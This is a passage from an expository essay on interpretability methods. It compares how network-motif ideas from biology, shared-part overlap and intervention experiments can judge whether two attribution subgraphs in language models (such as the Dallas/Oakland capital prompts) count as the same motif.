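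*The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* also describes an intermediate case, in which the loop has delays in both directions for one choice of rates. With other signs, the loop can produce a pulse or speed up a response. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* traces the loop's essential behaviours to the difference in delay between its two routes and the logic by which the output combines them, neither of which appears in a wiring diagram.

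Schwarze and Porter (2020), in *Motifs for Processes on Networks*, distinguish a structure motif, which is a small pattern of edges, from a process motif, which is a set of walks that signals can take along the edges. Many different process motifs can occur on one feedforward loop.

### Why the delay does not carry over to attribution graphs

The Dallas loop does not work in the same way, as a filter that promotes "Austin" only after the evidence has persisted for long enough. An attribution graph describes one forward pass, the model's run from the prompt to its prediction of the next token. Each feature has one activation value at each position. Nothing accumulates or decays, and the prompt does not switch on or off partway through. The layers do impose an order, but a late feature's input is the sum of everything earlier layers wrote, so a contribution that took four steps has the same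 effect as an equal one that took one step.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that feature circuits are also acyclic. They have no delays, so at most the biological loop's gate could carry over, and the graph doesn't show that gate because the contributions along its edges only add up.

Two attribution subgraphs can match exactly in wiring, signs and weights and still differ in how their parts combine. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 2 units directly from the Dallas features and 2 from the Texas features, for a total of 4. With a threshold of 3 it needs both inputs, like an AND gate, while with a threshold of 1 either input is enough, like an OR gate. On the Dallas prompt, the feature's activation is 4 in both cases, and the two attribution graphs have the same edges with the same weights. Removing the Texas contribution would reduce the activation to 0 if the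 threshold is 3, but only to 2 if it is 1.

### The dispute in biology

Milo and colleagues suggested that patterns far more common than chance would predict are building blocks that evolution kept because they were useful. Critics disputed both the claim about chance and the claim about usefulness.

Yael Artzy-Randrup and colleagues made the first objection in a 2004 comment in *Science*. A null model, the set of random graphs that defines what to expect by chance, has to include every ordinary reason for the pattern, such as the fact that neurons mostly connect to their neighbours. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues built toy networks in which nearby nodes were more likely to connect, and found some of the same over-represented patterns as in real networks, even though the toy networks had not been selected for function. Milo and colleagues replied that the toy networks did not reproduce the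 full profiles of the real ones.

Later work on the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose neural wiring is almost completely known, gave the critics considerable support. *The interplay of microscopic and mesoscopic structure in complex networks* (2010) compared the worm's network with 1,000 randomised versions that preserved each neuron's numbers of incoming, outgoing and two-way links. Of the 16 triads, 11 had very unusual counts. Once the null model also allowed for larger groups of neurons with similar connections, only 3 triads had counts it could not explain. A poor baseline can also mislead in studies of artificial networks. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) found that an apparent advantage of brain-derived wiring disappeared when the comparison networks had the same degrees. The result held across five rewired graphs.

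The second objection was that a pattern can be common without having a typical function. In *Network motifs: structure does not determine function* (2006), Ingram, Stumpf and Stark modelled the bi-fan, in which two genes each regulate the same two others. They found that the bi-fan has no characteristic behaviour, because its response varies widely with the strengths and types of its connections.

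A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, trained all 4,096 possible wirings of four artificial neurons on each of the 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs. Some wirings learned almost none of the functions, and others learned nearly all of them. Counts of three-node patterns predicted almost perfectly how many functions a wiring could learn. But the counts cannot be used to tell which function a trained network computes, because a wiring that can learn 60,000 functions has the same counts whichever one it has learned. Apart from the number of connections, the best predictors were the numbers of two- and three-node cycles. Attribution graphs have no cycles, so these numbers would be zero for every prompt.

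*Motifs emerge from function in model gene regulatory networks* (Burda, Krzywicki and colleagues, 2011) provides evidence on the other side. The study simulated networks of 16 genes and kept those that performed a chosen function. Networks chosen for settling into one of several steady states relied on pairs of genes that inhibited each other and activated themselves. Those with four steady states had about three such pairs on average, compared with 0.002 in randomised versions. In networks chosen for repeating a cycle, these pairs disappeared and were replaced by four-gene patterns, including the bi-fan.

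Although function can therefore shape wiring, at least in a model, inferring function from wiring is harder. Burda and colleagues could tell their two groups apart by motifs, but they knew in advance there were only two functions. They also found that a very large number of differently wired networks could perform the same function, and the count kept rising as they sampled more. Researchers have likewise found circuits in language models that perform the same function with different edges.

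Adding node types makes wiring a better guide to function. In *Colored motifs reveal computational building blocks in the C. elegans brain*, Qian, Hintze and Adami (2010) labelled each of the worm's neurons as sensory, motor or interneuron (a neuron that connects other neurons). Of the 273 labelled patterns, 40 were significantly over-represented. The most over-represented three-node pattern was the chain from sensory neuron to interneuron to motor neuron, although a plain three-node chain had not been significant in earlier counts. The labelled chain's function is easy to guess because it carries information from the senses to the muscles.

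Most of this gain came from knowledge outside the wiring, because the labels already describe what the neurons do. Qian and colleagues say that a different choice of types would give different results and that some neurons fit two types. A typed match between attribution graphs would depend on labels in the same way. Anatomists had studied the worm's neurons for decades before anyone counted motifs, but a feature's label usually comes from the analyst who wants to compare the graphs.

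In *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013), the philosophers Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argue that a mechanism's organisation can explain its behaviour even when the description leaves out most facts about its parts. They use Alon's motifs as an example. If a coherent loop with an AND gate filters out brief signals, it does so whether its parts are proteins or transistors, and describing the chemistry would obscure what the cases have in common.

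This is a good argument for abstraction, but the explanation depends on the signs, the gate and the time Y takes to build up, as well as the arrows. For an attribution graph, the comparable task is to find out which behaviour follows from additive edges within one forward pass. One candidate is partial redundancy. If the direct and indirect routes both promote the output, removing the intermediate step should leave some support from the direct route. This should hold for any coherent loop, whatever its subject, although the size of the effect would depend on the weights and thresholds.

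How a loop connects to the nodes around it matters too. Kashtan and colleagues found that gene networks, the worm's neurons and electronic chips all contain many feedforward loops but combine them differently. In bacteria and yeast, one input and one intermediate typically control several outputs. In the worm, several inputs usually share an intermediate and an output. In the chips, most loops belong to a five-node arrangement that forms part of a standard circuit for "exclusive or" (one input or the other, but not both). Someone looking at only three nodes at a time would count all of these as the same motif.

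### A census of attribution graphs

In February 2026, Michael J. Kenney applied the triad census to 99 attribution graphs from nine task categories. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) lists Kenney's tool among its community projects. Kenney reported the census in a forum post that the site's automated filter rejected, so it is better to treat the census as an illustration of the method than as established evidence.

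Feedforward loops were more common than in the randomised graphs in all 99 cases, with an average Z-score of 25.7, so having more loops than chance does not distinguish any graph in the sample from the others. Chains were more common in 97% of cases. The average profiles of the task categories were nearly alike, with cosine similarities from 0.90 to 0.998. In a test that shuffled the category labels 10,000 times, no two categories were more similar than random groups of graphs would be. Individual patterns varied in strength between tasks, and graph statistics may be useful for other purposes, such as predicting reasoning errors.

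The result about loops also has a problem. According to the post, the random graphs preserved each node's degree and kept every edge pointing from an earlier layer to a later one. Such graphs are acyclic, so they cannot contain a two-way edge (A→B and B→A), and the real graphs have none either. For patterns that include one, the real count, the random average and the standard deviation should all be zero, which leaves the Z-score undefined. Yet the post reports average Z-scores between −15 and −17 for five of these patterns. Scores that low require random graphs with many two-way edges, so the randomisation cannot have kept the layer order as described.

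This mistake would make feedforward loops look more special than they are. In a graph whose edges all point forward, any three mutually connected nodes must form a feedforward loop. If edges can also point backward, some triangles become cycles, and some pairs of nodes are joined by two edges, which leaves fewer edges to form triangles.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. The census graph for the bomb prompt has 69 nodes and 876 edges. Placing those edges at random produces about 2,730 feedforward loops on average if every edge must point forward, but only about 1,100 if edges can point in either direction. A forward-pointing graph with no other structure would therefore seem to have about two and a half times as many loops as chance predicts. The actual randomisation preserved the nodes' degrees, which limits backward edges, so the inflation was probably smaller. How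 much of the bomb graph's Z-score of 19 would remain under a correct null model is unknown.

The similarity between tasks has the same problem. Ten of the 16 triads are impossible in an acyclic graph. If they receive large negative scores in every graph, they make all the profiles more alike. By the average scores in the post, the five patterns with two-way edges account for more than half of the sum of squared scores across seven patterns (those five, the loop and the chain). Much of the agreement between task types may therefore reflect patterns that no attribution graph can contain.

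Near-duplicate features could inflate the count further. Suppose five Dallas features each feed all six Texas features, and every feature in both groups feeds all four "say Austin" features. An analyst would draw one loop between three supernodes, but the census would count 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 loops. Randomising the edges breaks up the groups and removes most of these loops. Similarly, most of the apparent motifs in the worm's network came from groups of neurons with similar connections.

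A better census would need a stricter baseline. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), an anonymous position paper that reports no experiments, calls for null models that preserve architecture, density, degrees and layer order. Null models for attribution graphs should probably also preserve token order, since information in the underlying language model flows only from earlier positions to later ones. The paper also proposes, as an untested claim, that motif profiles can sort fine-tuned models by behaviour, and says this claim would fail if the profiles collapsed under a properly calibrated null model. No published census of attribution graphs appears to have met this standard.

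### Edges that depend on the threshold

All these comparisons assume it is clear which edges a graph has. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) tested how much the edges depend on pruning. For each prompt, Parekh computed one attribution graph and pruned it with nine combinations of node and edge thresholds, for example keeping few nodes but many of their edges, or many nodes but few edges. The test used 50 short factual prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 20 on Llama-3.2-1B, two small open models.

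Parekh compared the surviving edges with the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number found in either. The average for two prunings of the same graph was 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. If each pruning kept 100 edges, an index of 0.33 would mean they shared about 50. The model, prompt and original graph were identical, so the analyst's settings caused the entire difference.

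Patterns of several edges are even more fragile, because a feedforward loop survives only if all three of its edges do. If half the edges in one pruned graph also appear in the other, and each edge survives independently, only one loop in eight appears in both. Strong edges probably tend to survive together, which would make the real figure higher. Losing one edge can also turn one pattern into another. If pruning removes the shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin", it leaves a chain. If it removes the corresponding shortcut from only the Oakland graph, the two subgraphs no longer match under the induced test.

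In the census, changing the pruning threshold for a single graph gave profiles with cosine similarities between 0.84 and 0.99. This suggests that an analyst's settings could change a profile about as much as a change of task did. The comparison is imperfect because the task figures are averages over many graphs, and averaging smooths out differences.

To remedy this, Parekh scores each edge by the share of settings under which it survives. Edges that survive under every setting form the core, those that survive under at least half are contingent, and the rest count as noise. The core contained about one-fortieth of the edges that survived under at least one setting, but carried about 81% of the full graph's total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. Copying activations at the core nodes from a prompt with a different answer moved the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared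 with 6.8 for the same number of randomly chosen nodes.

Core edges are therefore the safest to match. But an edge's score depends on which settings the analyst tried, and Parekh leaves open whether the same stability would hold for larger models and more complex tasks.

Grouping features into supernodes also changes the wiring and can create cycles. For example, a capital-city feature in layer 6 might receive an edge from a Texas feature in layer 3 and send one to another Texas feature in layer 9. If an analyst merges the two Texas features, the resulting supernode and the capital-city feature have edges in both directions, although the original graph had no cycle. A matching program run on the grouped graph would compare the analyst's groups along with the model's computation.

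### What wiring implies for the two pairs of prompts

The Dallas and Oakland diagrams match under most structural tests. Lindsey and colleagues drew them with corresponding groups and edges, and matching nodes by their wiring pairs Texas with California, as it should. The match fails only if the test requires identical labels, because one graph has Texas where the other has California, or if pruning removes an edge from one graph but leaves its counterpart in the other.

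The Dallas and bomb diagrams also match on small patterns. Each contains a chain of three groups, with a second input to the last group. In the Dallas diagram, the chain runs from Dallas to Texas to "say Austin", and the second input is "say a capital". In the bomb diagram, the chain runs from "bomb" to the bombs and weapons group to "making a bomb", and the second input is "make". The basic test finds the same pattern in both, and requiring the signs to agree makes no difference because all these edges are positive. The induced test might not find a match, because the Dallas diagram has a shortcut edge from Dallas to "say Austin" that the bomb diagram may lack.

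| Structural test | Dallas and Oakland | Dallas and bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Small pattern, basic test | Match | Match |
| Small pattern with signs, basic test | Match | Match |
| Whole diagram, no labels | Match | No match |
| General labels, such as "a place" | Match | No match |
| Specific labels, such as "Texas" | No match | No match |

The full diagrams in the second pair differ mainly because the route from "bomb" to the refusal has more steps. An analyst could remove most of that difference, without changing the model, by merging the groups for making a bomb, dangerous weapon requests and harmful requests into a single "danger" supernode. General labels separate the pairs more reliably, but an analyst has to supply them by describing what the nodes do. Based on wiring and signs alone, the small subgraphs in both pairs count as the same motif, so the structural criterion accepts the mismatch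 as well as the plausible match.

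## Evidence from shared parts: features, neurons and attention heads in common

Another way to compare two subgraphs is to list the model parts each one uses and measure how much the lists overlap. Within a single model, this looks more promising than comparing wiring, because damaging a part that both subgraphs use should harm both answers. But the analyst has to choose whether to count features, neurons or whole attention heads, and how much overlap to require.

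### Overlap and the need for a clustering rule

The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which Parekh used to compare different prunings of one graph. For two sets of parts $A$ and $B$,

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0.

Suppose three subgraphs use the features {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} and {3,4,5}, and an analyst counts two subgraphs as the same motif if their Jaccard index is at least 0.5. The first and second subgraphs share two of the four features found in either, so their index is 0.5 and they count as the same motif. So do the second and third. But the first and third share only one feature of five, so their index is 0.2 and they count as different motifs. This is inconsistent because being the same motif has to be transitive, meaning that if the first and third subgraphs are both the same motif as the second, they must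 be the same motif as each other.

A threshold therefore can't sort subgraphs into motifs without a clustering rule, and different rules produce different catalogues from the same overlaps. Single linkage admits a subgraph to a group if it is close enough to any one member, which puts all three into one motif. Complete linkage requires it to be close enough to every member, which leaves two motifs. Average linkage uses the mean overlap with the group's members. Once {1,2,3} and {2,3,4} are grouped, {3,4,5} has a mean overlap of 0.35 with them and stays out. The two possible first mergers are tied, so {1,2,3} could just as easily have been left out instead.

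Very strict thresholds reduce the problem. The distance $1-J$ obeys the triangle inequality, so if one subgraph overlaps with each of two others by 0.9, those two must overlap with each other by at least 0.8. Few of the circuits researchers have compared come close to that much overlap, except when the parts being counted are very large.

### Twenty-five heads in common

Early evidence that a model reuses parts across tasks came from GPT-2 Medium, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the model's circuits for two tasks. The first, indirect object identification, is a standard test case in circuit research. Given "When Anna and Paul left the party, Paul handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". The second, Colored Objects, lists three household objects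 with their colours and asks for the colour of one.

To find the circuits, Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on a different prompt and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. They then worked backwards to the heads that fed the important ones. On both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word (the second "Paul", or the object in the question), and "mover" heads later copy a word from the prompt to the output. Between these steps, inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name in the names task, while "content gatherer" heads steer them towards the object being asked about in the colours task.

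Of the 32 heads that appeared in either circuit, 25 appeared in both, a Jaccard index of 0.78. Two random sets of similar size from the model's 384 heads would share about two heads. Merullo and colleagues took the overlap as evidence that the model builds different behaviours from a few general algorithms. To support this, they made four heads behave on the colour task as they do on the name task, which raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%.

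They also looked at two tasks that they expected to differ more. GPT-2 Medium uses 18 components to complete the end year of a war that began in 1732. Four of these are also in the colour circuit, and three are in the name circuit. To name the capital of a country, the model uses 16 components, four of which are in both the colour and name circuits. All four are mover heads. These overlaps of 17% to 25% are fractions of one circuit's size, so they are not comparable with the 78%, which is a fraction of the union. On the Jaccard index, the end-year and colour circuits would overlap by only about 0.1. Merullo and colleagues say they do not have a full solution for quantifying overlap.

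The results differed in larger versions of GPT-2. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten most important heads were the same for names and colours. In GPT-2 XL, none were, although several heads acted as movers on both tasks. A larger model has more ways to compute the same answer. If the two tasks do share an algorithm, the shared-parts criterion would identify it in the medium-sized model but not in the largest.

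### Reliable parts and distinctive parts

Like counts of wiring patterns, the overlap between two tasks needs a baseline. The natural one is the overlap between unrelated tasks, because high overlap means little if any two tasks overlap as much.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about coloured objects, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. They used five open models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters and 1,000 examples of each task. They scored every part of the model on each example and defined a task's circuit as the parts that scored in the top 10% on at least half of its examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons.

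Li and Subramani then computed two quantities. Reuse is the average share of one example's circuit that belongs to the circuit for the whole task. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop from removing other tasks' circuits. If switching off the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and switching off the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 20 points on average, the gap is 40 points. A gap near zero means that removing a task's own circuit hurts accuracy on that task about as much as removing other tasks' circuits does on average.

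They repeated everything with two scoring methods. EAP-IG estimates what would happen if a part took the value it has on a slightly altered prompt. RelP makes a similar estimate but uses different rules for passing credit back through the layers.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
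| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Attention heads and blocks recur reliably across examples, but they barely distinguish one task from another. Matching two prompts by their heads and blocks barely helps predict whether removing one prompt's circuit will damage performance on the other, because it usually does even when the prompts are unrelated. Neurons do distinguish tasks, but so few of them recur that two examples of the same task would usually fail to match.

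The contrast held whether Li and Subramani switched parts off by setting them to zero or to their average value. They did not test larger models or tasks with several steps.

### Why large parts match too easily and small parts too rarely

Some of the overlap between large parts occurs because there are so few to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, or 234 parts in total. The top 10% is 24 parts, and under EAP-IG nearly all of them are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least about 0.85 whatever the tasks are.

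Circuits can vary more in the other models, but MLP blocks are common there too. In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani found 17 parts that belonged to all six task circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Each MLP block in that model contains 8,192 neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block without depending on any of the same neurons.

Small parts, by contrast, can differ even when the computation is the same. A neuron that matters for 47 + 63 may not matter for 12 + 35, even if the model adds both pairs of numbers in the same way. When several neurons carry similar information, small differences between prompts can also change which of them reach the top 10%, and a neuron just below that cutoff counts as absent.

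Li and Subramani also tested sparse autoencoder features, which are meant to isolate one concept each, on Gemma 2 2B. The results were close to those for neurons. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and at least 91% for heads and blocks on every task. Most of the improvement over neurons came from the addition task. Features were also about as specific as neurons. Their main advantage was that they produced smaller circuits, with an average of 226 features per task compared with 2,242 neurons.

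On indirect object identification, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left the model's accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features instead reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. The second experiment removed several times as many features, so the comparison is not quite even. Li and Subramani nevertheless conclude that the recurring features encode the prompt's template, while the features that pick out the name differ from one example to the next. This is a serious concern for any claim based on overlap, because prompts in these studies usually share most of their words, and two subgraphs may have many features in common simply because their prompts contain the same sentence frame.

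The circuits also depended on the scoring method. Circuits of heads and blocks found by EAP-IG and RelP for the same task in the same model had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did, and overlap figures from studies that use different methods are not comparable.

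These results weaken the inference Merullo and colleagues drew from their 78% figure but don't refute it. Li and Subramani object that earlier studies could not tell whether two tasks shared a part because they shared an algorithm or because every task needs that part. Merullo and colleagues had a partial answer, because the circuits for their end-year and capital-city tasks overlapped much less with those for the other two tasks. Their main comparison also counted only attention heads, while much of the overlap Li and Subramani found is in MLP blocks.

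The mover heads may show only that the last step is the same, because the names and colours tasks both require the model to copy a word from the prompt. This doubt is narrower and harder to dismiss, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises a similar one about its own experiments. Its two tasks both end in a yes-or-no answer, so shared parts could belong to the answering step and not to the reasoning before it. The paper concludes from earlier work that reuse can occur but that nobody should assume it in a new setting.

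### The same head with different signals

The information that an attention head receives is another possible unit, between a whole head and a single neuron. Attribution graphs like the one for the Dallas prompt freeze the attention patterns, so they leave out why a head attends where it does. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace that missing part for one prompt at a time in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*.

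Before normalisation, the attention that a head pays from a destination token $d$ to a source token $s$ is

$$A'_{ds} = x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d^{\top}u_k)(v_k^{\top}x_s)$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two positions and $\Omega$ is a matrix of the head's own weights. The second expression splits $\Omega$ into separate channels. Each channel $k$ has a strength $\sigma_k$, a direction $u_k$ that the head reads at the destination and a direction $v_k$ that it reads at the source.

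A signal is the output of one earlier component along one of these channels. Franco and colleagues start from the components that directly promote the answer. For each head, they rank the possible signals by how much they raise its attention to the source token, then remove them in order until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit. They repeat the procedure for the heads that sent those signals, and continue until no heads remain to trace.

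To compare prompts, they list every combination of edge and channel in each circuit, compute the Jaccard distance $1-J$ between every pair of lists, and group the circuits by average linkage. The number of groups depends on the distance at which they cut the resulting tree.

Franco and colleagues applied this to 3,000 prompts for indirect object identification. The prompts used 15 wordings, and in each the recipient (here Anna) could be named first in the opening clause ("Anna and Paul") or second ("Paul and Anna"). In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clean groups by name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed many small groups that depended on the wording and little on name order. Two of the wordings that the study compares in detail for Pythia differ only in whether the two people were working at a place or commuting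 to it. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits did not group cleanly by either name order or wording.

These signals may explain why order matters so much in GPT-2 Small. When the recipient comes second, four heads write a signal onto the recipient's name that marks it as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at the final word, "to". Because the two match, head (9,9), the tenth head in the tenth layer, attends from "to" to the recipient's name and copies it to the output. When the recipient comes first, the second-item signal would pick out the wrong person. Head (9,9) then relies on more general cues about repeated and parallel structure.

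Head (9,9) does the same job in both cases, but the signals that reach it at the final word point in roughly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is negative). It therefore counts as a shared part if we compare heads, but as a difference if we compare signals. Conversely, the signals into head (3,2) in one group closely match those into head (4,7) in the other, so two different heads seem to handle similar information. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive.

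The results for other languages follow the same pattern. In mGPT, a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese use many of the same heads. Their signals group first by the order of the names and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing the most.

Franco and colleagues separated the prompt types better when they used finer units. Describing circuits by edges gave clearer groups than describing them by heads, and adding the channels made the groups clearer still. But "better" here means that the groups matched the researchers' own templates more closely. Some groups in Gemma mixed prompts with different name orders and wordings, and might follow a distinction that nobody had labelled.

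### When two features count as one

Heads and neurons have fixed positions in a model, so two analysts can easily agree on whether they are looking at the same one. A learned feature belongs to an auxiliary network, and its identity depends on how that network was trained.

Suppose a small dictionary has a single feature for American states. It would be active on both the Dallas prompt and the Oakland prompt, and the two middle steps would match perfectly. A larger dictionary might split it into a Texas feature and a California feature, and the overlap would drop from 1 to 0 without any change in the language model. Overlap can also be affected by absorption, where a general feature doesn't fire on some of the cases it seems to cover because a more specific feature fires instead. For instance, a "Texas" feature might fire on "Houston" but not on "Dallas" if the dictionary also has a Dallas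 feature that carries the information about Texas. Training the same kind of dictionary twice from different random starting values can also produce different features.

Li and Subramani cite such problems as reasons to be careful with feature circuits. Their check suggests that splitting isn't the main cause of low reuse, at least in Gemma 2 2B. When they repeated three tasks with dictionaries four times as large, reuse stayed the same on two and fell slightly on addition.

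Features can also look meaningful when they are not. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. A readable feature shared by two subgraphs is therefore weak evidence of a shared motif unless an experiment shows that the model uses the feature.

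### Returning to neurons

These difficulties are one reason to use a model's own neurons. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is the same neuron for everyone who downloads the model, and nobody has to train a dictionary to find it.

Researchers had set neurons aside partly because circuits built from them seemed too large. Arora and colleagues attributed much of this apparent size to earlier comparisons using the output of the MLP block, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Measuring each neuron's own activation gave circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better scoring method as well, around 200 neurons were enough to account almost completely for how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

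Arora and colleagues' tracing procedure returned 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They picked 23 by hand and sorted these into six groups like those that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. Changing the strength of one neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8079, was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions about state capitals. This is good evidence for a shared part because the same experiment on the same neuron worked on many prompts.

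Neurons might still be poor units if each one did several unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles", the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activity, have one main job in the open model Qwen3-32B. The figure depends on what counts as "one thing". One neuron in the essay first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Tigges and colleagues describe a "Colorado" neuron that has a rare second use for tornadoes. Whether such a neuron has one job or two is the same kind of question as whether two subgraphs are one motif.

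Work Anthropic published in November 2026 looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. A neuron always writes along one fixed direction, and Shone and Dunlap found that this direction keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. In one of their examples, a neuron promotes "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about who wrote a Gospel and the other about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron does the same thing in both prompts, but that doesn't suggest they share much else. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so one shared neuron is probably a small part of how the model recalls any fact.

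Models are also easier to compare by their neurons than by features from separately trained dictionaries. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model. This extends the shared-parts criterion from a single model to its fine-tuned versions, but not to models trained from scratch.

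Neurons may be less suitable units for comparing subgraphs in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Returning to neurons settles what counts as the same part, but it doesn't solve the problem of low reuse, since Li and Subramani measured that reuse on neurons.

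### Dallas, Oakland and the bomb request

We can make a rough calculation for the first pair using the 23 neurons that Arora and colleagues selected for the Dallas question. Six belong to the "capital" group, six to "state", two to "Dallas", two to "Texas", four to "say a capital" and three to "say Austin". Suppose an Oakland circuit in the same model keeps the 16 "capital", "state" and "say a capital" neurons and replaces the other seven with seven new ones.

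| What the analyst counts | Shared | Found in either | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| Neurons | 16 | 30 | 0.53 |
| Neurons, leaving out the groups for words in the prompt | 4 | 14 | 0.29 |

With a threshold of one half, the two subgraphs count as the same motif when the analyst compares neurons but not when the analyst compares groups. Most of the shared neurons are in the "capital" and "state" groups, which respond to words that appear in both prompts. Without those two groups and the group for the city's name, the overlap falls well below one half. The subgraphs still share the "say a capital" neurons, but they share none in the step that retrieves the state.

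Whether the Dallas and bomb prompts count as the same motif depends on the size of the parts being compared. Lindsey and colleagues' diagrams for the two prompts share no named group of features, and Li and Subramani found almost no neurons in common between unrelated tasks, so comparing either features or neurons gives the expected result of no match. Nobody has published the overlap in heads and MLP blocks for this pair. If it were near the average of 0.56 that Li and Subramani found between different tasks under EAP-IG, recalling a state capital and refusing to help with a bomb would count as the same motif.

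## Evidence from interventions: swapping and removing parts across prompts

Counting shared parts can mislead because it does not test what the model does with them. In an intervention experiment, a researcher tests this by changing part of the model's activity during a run and seeing how the answer changes. Two subgraphs are the same motif by the intervention criterion if changing corresponding parts has corresponding effects.

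### Removing, patching and swapping

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a part's contribution. To ablate the Texas features on the Dallas prompt, a researcher overwrites their activations, lets the later layers run, and checks how far the probability of "Austin" falls. The new value can be zero (zero ablation), the part's average over many prompts (mean ablation), or its value on another prompt (resample ablation). Zero is a normal value for a feature, since most features are inactive most of the time. But attention heads and MLP blocks rarely output zero, so zeroing one can disrupt later layers even if it was unimportant.

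Activation patching copies a value from one prompt to another, and takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the Dallas prompt and record its activations.
2. Run it on the Oakland prompt and record those too.
3. Run it on the Dallas prompt again, but overwrite one part with its value from the Oakland run.

If copying a part's activations from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt makes "Austin" less likely and "Sacramento" more likely, the part carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Copying from Dallas to Oakland tests whether the part is enough to make the model answer "Austin". Patching between these prompts would miss the "say a capital" features. The model needs them in both cases, but their activations should be similar on both prompts, so exchanging them would change little.

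In an interchange intervention, researchers predict the result of a patch before making it. If the middle step holds the state that contains the city, replacing its value on the Dallas prompt with its value on the Oakland prompt should make the model answer "Sacramento". Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. The formal theory of causal abstraction uses this kind of test to compare a network with a proposed algorithm.

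### California in the Dallas prompt

Lindsey and colleagues first inhibited each group of features on the Dallas prompt by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unaffected. The model's answers also changed in sensible ways, to other state capitals when the Dallas features were inhibited and to completions that were not capitals when "say a capital" was inhibited.

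Some effects on other features are less informative than they look. The procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effect on features before that layer agrees with the attribution graph by construction. It also reuses the attention patterns from the normal run. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

The graphs predict the effects of interventions fairly well over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating it. When they made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

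In the swap experiment, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features they had found on the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in features for other places also changed the answer to match. Some places that are not US states needed a stronger injection, which Lindsey and colleagues suggest may mean that those places' features fit less naturally into the circuit.

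These results are good evidence that the later part of the computation, which turns "Texas" into "Austin" on this prompt, can also turn "California" into "Sacramento". Memorising the whole sentence would not explain this. But the experiment does not test the step from city to state, because the researchers put the California features in by hand. The model could get from Dallas to Texas and from Oakland to California in quite different ways, and the results would be the same.

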